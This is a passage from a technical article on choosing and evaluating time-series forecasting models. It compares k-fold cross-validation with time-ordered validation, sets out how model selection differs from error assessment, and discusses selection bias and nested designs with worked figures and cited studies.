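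The researchers measured each model's error relative to that of a forecast that repeats the value from the same season in the previous cycle. In the main experiment, they withheld 30 percent of the series from training and estimation to imitate products or sensors that appear later. The split by date had an average absolute miss of 0.109, compared with 0.120 to 0.141 for the six alternatives. When all the series were available from the start, its average miss was 0.092. Five of the alternatives averaged 0.105 to 0.127, and the sixth averaged 14.3, which must reflect at least one extreme failure.

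The split by date came closest to the true error on average, but in the main experiment it underestimated the error in 32 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for k-fold across series. K-fold across series tests the model on series it wasn't trained on, which makes the task harder and raises the estimate. A higher estimate is useful when new series will keep appearing, but it was no closer to the true error on average, even in the experiment that included new series.

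## Choosing a model versus reporting its error

The previous section compared procedures by how close their error estimates came to the true error. A forecaster choosing between models needs them ranked in the right order, which a procedure can do even when its error estimates are wrong for every model. Statisticians call choosing a model "model selection" and estimating the chosen model's error "model assessment".

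### Which errors cancel

Suppose model A has a true expected squared error of 1.00 and model B has one of 1.05. The series has 200 rows, so the standard error of each estimate is about 0.10 for five-fold cross-validation and 0.22 for a 40-row holdout, as in the earlier example. Both models face the same shocks, so their estimates tend to be too high or too low together. If s is the standard error of each estimate and r is the correlation between them, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of

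s·√(2(1 − r))

When r is 0.9, this is 0.045 for k-fold and 0.10 for the holdout. The table gives the chance of choosing the worse model, B, assuming the difference is normally distributed.

| Procedure | Average estimate for A | Average estimate for B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, no bias | 1.00 | 1.05 | 31% |
| K-fold, no bias | 1.00 | 1.05 | 13% |
| K-fold, both estimates 0.20 too low | 0.80 | 0.85 | 13% |
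| K-fold, only B's estimate 0.10 too low | 1.00 | 0.95 | 87% |

A shared bias of 0.20 would be a serious fault in a reported error, but it doesn't affect which model is chosen. Much of the noise also cancels because the two estimates are correlated. If they were independent, unbiased k-fold would choose B 36 percent of the time instead of 13 percent.

*Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) describes unbiasedness as "intrinsically unimportant for model selection" and warns that noisy estimates lead to bad choices. But bias does matter when it differs between models, as in the last row of the table. If B is flexible enough to exploit neighbouring rows and A is not, a leak lowers only B's error estimate. More data then makes the choice worse. With 800 rows and the same leak, k-fold would choose B 99 percent of the time.

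Time-ordered tests can also favour one candidate, because they train on less data. Suppose a small model has two coefficients and lacks a useful input, which adds 0.06 to its error, while a large model has ten coefficients and includes every useful input. With m training rows, their expected errors are about 1.06 + 2/m and 1 + 10/m. The large model has the lower error when both are fitted to all 200 rows (1.05 versus 1.07), and on average in five-fold cross-validation (1.063 versus 1.073). In a rolling-origin evaluation that starts after row 40, the small model has the lower average error (1.08 versus 1.10), because many of the tests use models fitted to short series. If the evaluation starts after row 100 instead, the large model is again better, but only slightly.

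### Tuning macroeconomic forecasts

Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, compared tuning methods by the accuracy of the resulting forecasts. They predicted US industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The forecasts were made 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead and covered the 456 months from 1980 to 2017.

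Every two years, the researchers reselected each model's settings, such as the number of lags, using only the data available by then. One method was shuffled five-fold cross-validation. Another was time-ordered validation on the last quarter of the available data, with the model refitted every 12 months. For linear models, they also used the BIC and the AIC, formulas that add a penalty for each coefficient to the error on the training data. The BIC's penalty is heavier except in very short series.

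The table shows the estimated effect of replacing the BIC with another method, in percentage points of variance explained. The small models used only lags of the target, and the large ones also used a few factors that summarise 134 economic series.

| Tuning method | All models, monthly | Large models, monthly | Small models, monthly | All models, quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled five-fold | −0.04 | −0.31 | +0.24 | −4.25 |
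| Time-ordered validation | −1.35 | −1.44 | −1.26 | −2.85 |
| AIC | −0.51 | −0.65 | −0.37 | −2.18 |

On the monthly data, k-fold and the BIC did best on average. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues recommend k-fold for models that need cross-validation, which include most nonlinear ones. The differences between selection methods are small compared with the gains from nonlinear models, which reached 23 points. Time-ordered validation's shortfall is statistically significant when the large and small models are tested separately, but not when they are pooled (standard error 0.80).

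K-fold should have been at a disadvantage here because forecasts several months ahead have overlapping errors, which bias its estimates. The researchers expected k-fold to underperform if the errors were correlated.

Some of the resulting bias was probably common to all the candidate settings and would cancel when they were compared, but the rest would favour larger models. Under Hansen's formula for slow-moving inputs, leave-one-out on 400 months makes each extra coefficient in a 12-month forecast look better than it is by up to 5.5 percent of the error variance. The true figure was probably much smaller, because the researchers had transformed the inputs to make them stationary. K-fold chose larger models than the BIC, but so did time-ordered validation. Larger models also seemed to forecast better in recessions, so a bias towards them may sometimes have helped.

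Lower noise is a more convincing explanation for k-fold's success. When the researchers tuned their models on data up to the end of 2007, the last quarter of the data began around 1996 and contained only the mild recession of 2001. The random folds also covered the deep recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s. This fits the finding that time-ordered validation did worse than k-fold mainly in recessions and that the model sizes it chose were more volatile. A time-ordered procedure that tested on more of the past might have narrowed the gap.

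The quarterly results weaken the recommendation. In forecasts of economic output, consumption, investment, income and prices, k-fold did 1.4 points worse than time-ordered validation, and both did worse than the BIC. The 1.4-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either effect, about 1.9, so it is weak evidence for time-ordered validation, but k-fold's advantage in the monthly data did not carry over. For large quarterly models, k-fold was 9.7 points worse than the BIC outside recessions and 3.6 points better during them.

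### Picking one of fifty models

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested ten procedures for choosing a forecasting model on 3,111 real series, of which 2,937 were daily series from the M4 competition. Each procedure used the first 70 percent of a series to choose among 50 models, including neural networks, random forests and linear regressions. All the models forecast one step ahead using only the series' past values. The researchers then compared the chosen model's error on the last 30 percent with the lowest error among the 50 models on that same portion.

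The procedures found the best model for only 7 to 10 percent of the series, compared with 2 percent for a random choice. Yet the chosen model was usually almost as accurate as the best one. The median loss in accuracy, counting correct choices as zero, ranged from 0.28 to 0.58 percent of the best model's root mean squared error.

| Procedure | Best model chosen | Median loss, all series | Under 1,000 values | Over 1,000 values |
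|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing window | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Blocked tenfold | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Blocked tenfold with a gap | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% | 0.26% |
| Shuffled tenfold | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Last 30% | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

In the same group's earlier study of 174 series, all of which are in this collection, shuffled k-fold was the worst procedure for estimating error. In the new study, it was only 0.04 points behind the best procedure for choosing a model. That difference hardly matters when the middle half of shuffled k-fold's losses across series spanned 0.78 points. Every procedure made some choices with very large losses. Only the single holdout was clearly worse than the others.

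The low success rates make the procedures look worse at choosing than they were. Many of the 50 models were versions of the same method with slightly different settings, so several probably had nearly equal errors. Which model counted as best also depended partly on chance in the final 30 percent of the data, so even a forecaster who knew every model's true expected error would often have picked a different one.

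Series length mattered more than the choice among the better procedures. In the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values, the losses were four to six times as large. On these series, shuffled k-fold did slightly better than the growing window, whose first tests use models fitted to very little data. Cerqueira and colleagues tried dropping the first 40 percent of the growing-window tests. The loss stayed at 1.39 percent when they averaged errors across tests, but fell from 1.44 to 1.30 percent when they averaged the models' ranks, which keeps one test with a huge error from determining the choice.

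All 50 models used only lags as inputs, so the study could not show what happens when a leak lowers the measured error of only some candidates. Its results therefore don't justify shuffling when choosing between, say, an autoregression and a decision tree that uses the date.

In the 2026 study of neural networks trained on many series, too, the procedure that best estimated error was not always the best at choosing a model. When 30 percent of the series were new at test time, splitting by date gave the closest error estimates, but the models it chose made the least accurate forecasts. Their average scaled error was 0.883, compared with 0.857 for the best procedure that also tested on unfamiliar series. Two of the 11 collections, weather and quarterly tourism, account for that whole gap. When no series were new, splitting by date led to the most accurate forecasts, with an average scaled error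 of 0.849. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that validation should match the population of series the model will forecast.

### Leave-one-out and leave-future-out

Bayesian forecasters face the same choice, between leave-one-out cross-validation and leave-future-out, the Bayesian form of rolling-origin evaluation. A Bayesian model combines prior assumptions with data to produce a probability distribution for each future value. The usual score is the sum of the log probability densities the model assigned to the values that occurred, and higher is better.

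Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, compared leave-one-out with leave-future-out on real data, using a score where higher is better. For an autoregression with four lags, fitted to 98 yearly water levels of Lake Huron, leave-one-out scored −88.9 and leave-future-out −93.5. For a smooth curve fitted to the dates of Kyoto's cherry blossom over 12 centuries, the scores were −2340.3 and −2345.7. They conclude that leave-one-out is too optimistic about forecasts, and in their simulations the problem was worst for series with a trend.

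Training size probably explains part of the difference. Fitting p parameters to m values lowers the expected log score of each prediction by about p/(2m). Leave-future-out started with 20 years of Lake Huron data, while leave-one-out always had 97. With six parameters and 78 predictions, the smaller training sets account for about 2.4 of the 4.6 points. The final model would use all 98 years, so leave-future-out probably somewhat understated how well it would predict. Each example involved a single model, so neither shows that leave-one-out would have chosen the wrong one.

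Leave-future-out cross-validation used to take a lot of computation because it required a new fit at every date. Bürkner and colleagues reduced the computation by reusing an earlier fit. They take the sets of parameter values from that fit and give more weight to those that predicted the newest observations well. They refit the model only when a few sets have most of the weight. This took three refits for 78 predictions on the Lake Huron data and six for 727 on the cherry blossom data.

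The gap between the two scores can be much larger when a model estimates a hidden level at each date. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) simulates a hidden level that follows a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.9 and is observed with very little noise. Leave-one-out then tests how well the model fills in a value from its neighbours, which is much easier than forecasting. The paper proposes leaving out a group of related observations along with the test value. In this example, the right group size makes the test as hard as forecasting at a given horizon, but this may not hold for other models.

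In *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023), Cooper, Simpson and colleagues compared two autoregressions on simulated stationary series of 100 values. One model included a useful outside input that the other lacked. Leave-future-out chose the worse model substantially more often than comparable methods that also trained on later data. The researchers attribute this to leave-future-out's smaller training sets. They are "not claiming" that training on later data gives nearly unbiased scores, only that it can improve the choice of model.

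Leave-one-out was not reliable either. When the series was strongly autocorrelated and the useful input had a weak effect, all the methods that scored one value at a time chose the worse model almost every time. Methods that left out a block and scored it jointly were much less affected, because a joint score accounts for how neighbouring values move together. Suppose a model expects two neighbouring values to have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The pair (1, −1) is as likely as the pair (1, 1) if the values are scored separately, but about 13,000 times less likely if they are scored jointly.

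Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest scoring single values first and moving to blocks if autocorrelation is strong or the result is close. In their detailed results, they assume the forecaster already knows the lag coefficients and the size of the shocks, so the error rates may differ in practice.

### Why the winner's score is too good

Even if every candidate's estimate is unbiased, the lowest one tends to be too low, because the winner is often a model that was lucky in the tests. Suppose n models all have the same true error. If their estimates are normally distributed with standard error s, and any two have correlation r, the expected score of the winner is

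true error − c(n)·s·√(1 − r)

where c(n) is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With a true error of 1 and s at 0.10, this gives:

| Number of candidates | Winner's score, r = 0 | Winner's score, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The problem affects time-ordered tests as much as k-fold, and noisier tests make it worse. It shrinks when one model is far better than the rest, because chance then has little effect on which model is chosen. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) lists the same influences: the number of candidates, their correlation, the sample size and how much better the best one is than the rest.

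Heavy tuning can therefore distort a comparison between two methods. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) gives the example of a method with one tuning parameter and a best validation error of 0.10, and another with five parameters and a best error of 0.06. The second method may have the lower error only because it had more chances to get a low one by luck. In the table, the best of 50 settings of one method would appear to beat the best of two settings of another by 5 percent, even if all 52 were equally good.

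Statisticians have proposed corrections that need no extra data. In *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009) take the setting with the lowest average error and compare its error in each fold with that of the fold's best setting. They then add the average difference to the chosen setting's average error. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) estimates the bias from the expected extremes of a group of scores, much like c(n) above. Neither correction would remove a leak or reveal that the series is changing. For that, the forecaster needs later data that was not used in the choice.

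### K-fold for tuning, later data for the final test

A forecaster can use k-fold to choose a model and a time-ordered test to report its error. With 200 rows and a one-step forecast, the procedure is:

1. Set aside rows 161 to 200.
2. Run five-fold cross-validation on rows 1 to 160 for every candidate, and choose the one with the lowest error.
3. Fit the chosen model to rows 1 to 160, test it once on rows 161 to 200, and report that error.
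4. Fit the model to all 200 rows before using it.

Longer forecast horizons need the usual gap before the test rows, and any scaling or input selection has to use only the first 160 rows.

The final test removes the bias from picking the best-scoring model, but with 40 rows its standard error is 0.22. It also gives a rough check on the k-fold score, whose standard error is about 0.11 on 160 rows. If k-fold gives 1.0 and the final test gives 1.5, the gap is about two standard errors, which suggests a leak or a change in the series.

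The forecaster must not use the final test to choose a model again. If five models are equally good and their error estimates have a correlation of 0.9, picking the one with the lowest error on those 40 rows would make the reported error about 8 percent too low.

Repeating the whole procedure at several dates gives a more precise result. The forecaster could tune on the first 120, 140, 160 and 180 rows in turn, and test each winner on the next 20 rows. That gives 80 test rows and a standard error of 0.16. With 50 candidates, tuning takes 1,000 fits and testing takes four more. Because the winner may change from date to date, the result measures the error of the whole method, including the tuning. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested k-fold in this way, so their study is direct evidence about the combined design.

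The design is a time-ordered form of nested cross-validation, which uses an inner set of splits to choose the model and an outer set to measure its error. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary nested cross-validation, with outer folds that rotate through all the observations. In a changing time series, those folds would partly test the model on old conditions, so a forecaster should put the outer tests in time order.

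*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) points out that a second level of cross-validation can give an unbiased estimate of the selected model's error, but that noise may still have influenced which model was selected. The extra testing does not improve that choice. With many candidates and a short series, the forecaster may do better to compare fewer models.

*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* recommends using time-ordered folds for tuning as well, and using the final test period only once. This is sensible for solar power because neighbouring hours share the same weather, and a flexible model can recognise them. Shuffled folds would then favour the most flexible settings, and the forecaster would discover the mistake only in the final test, after choosing a model. When all the candidates use only lags and their errors are uncorrelated, k-fold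 provides more test rows and is less likely to favour the wrong model.
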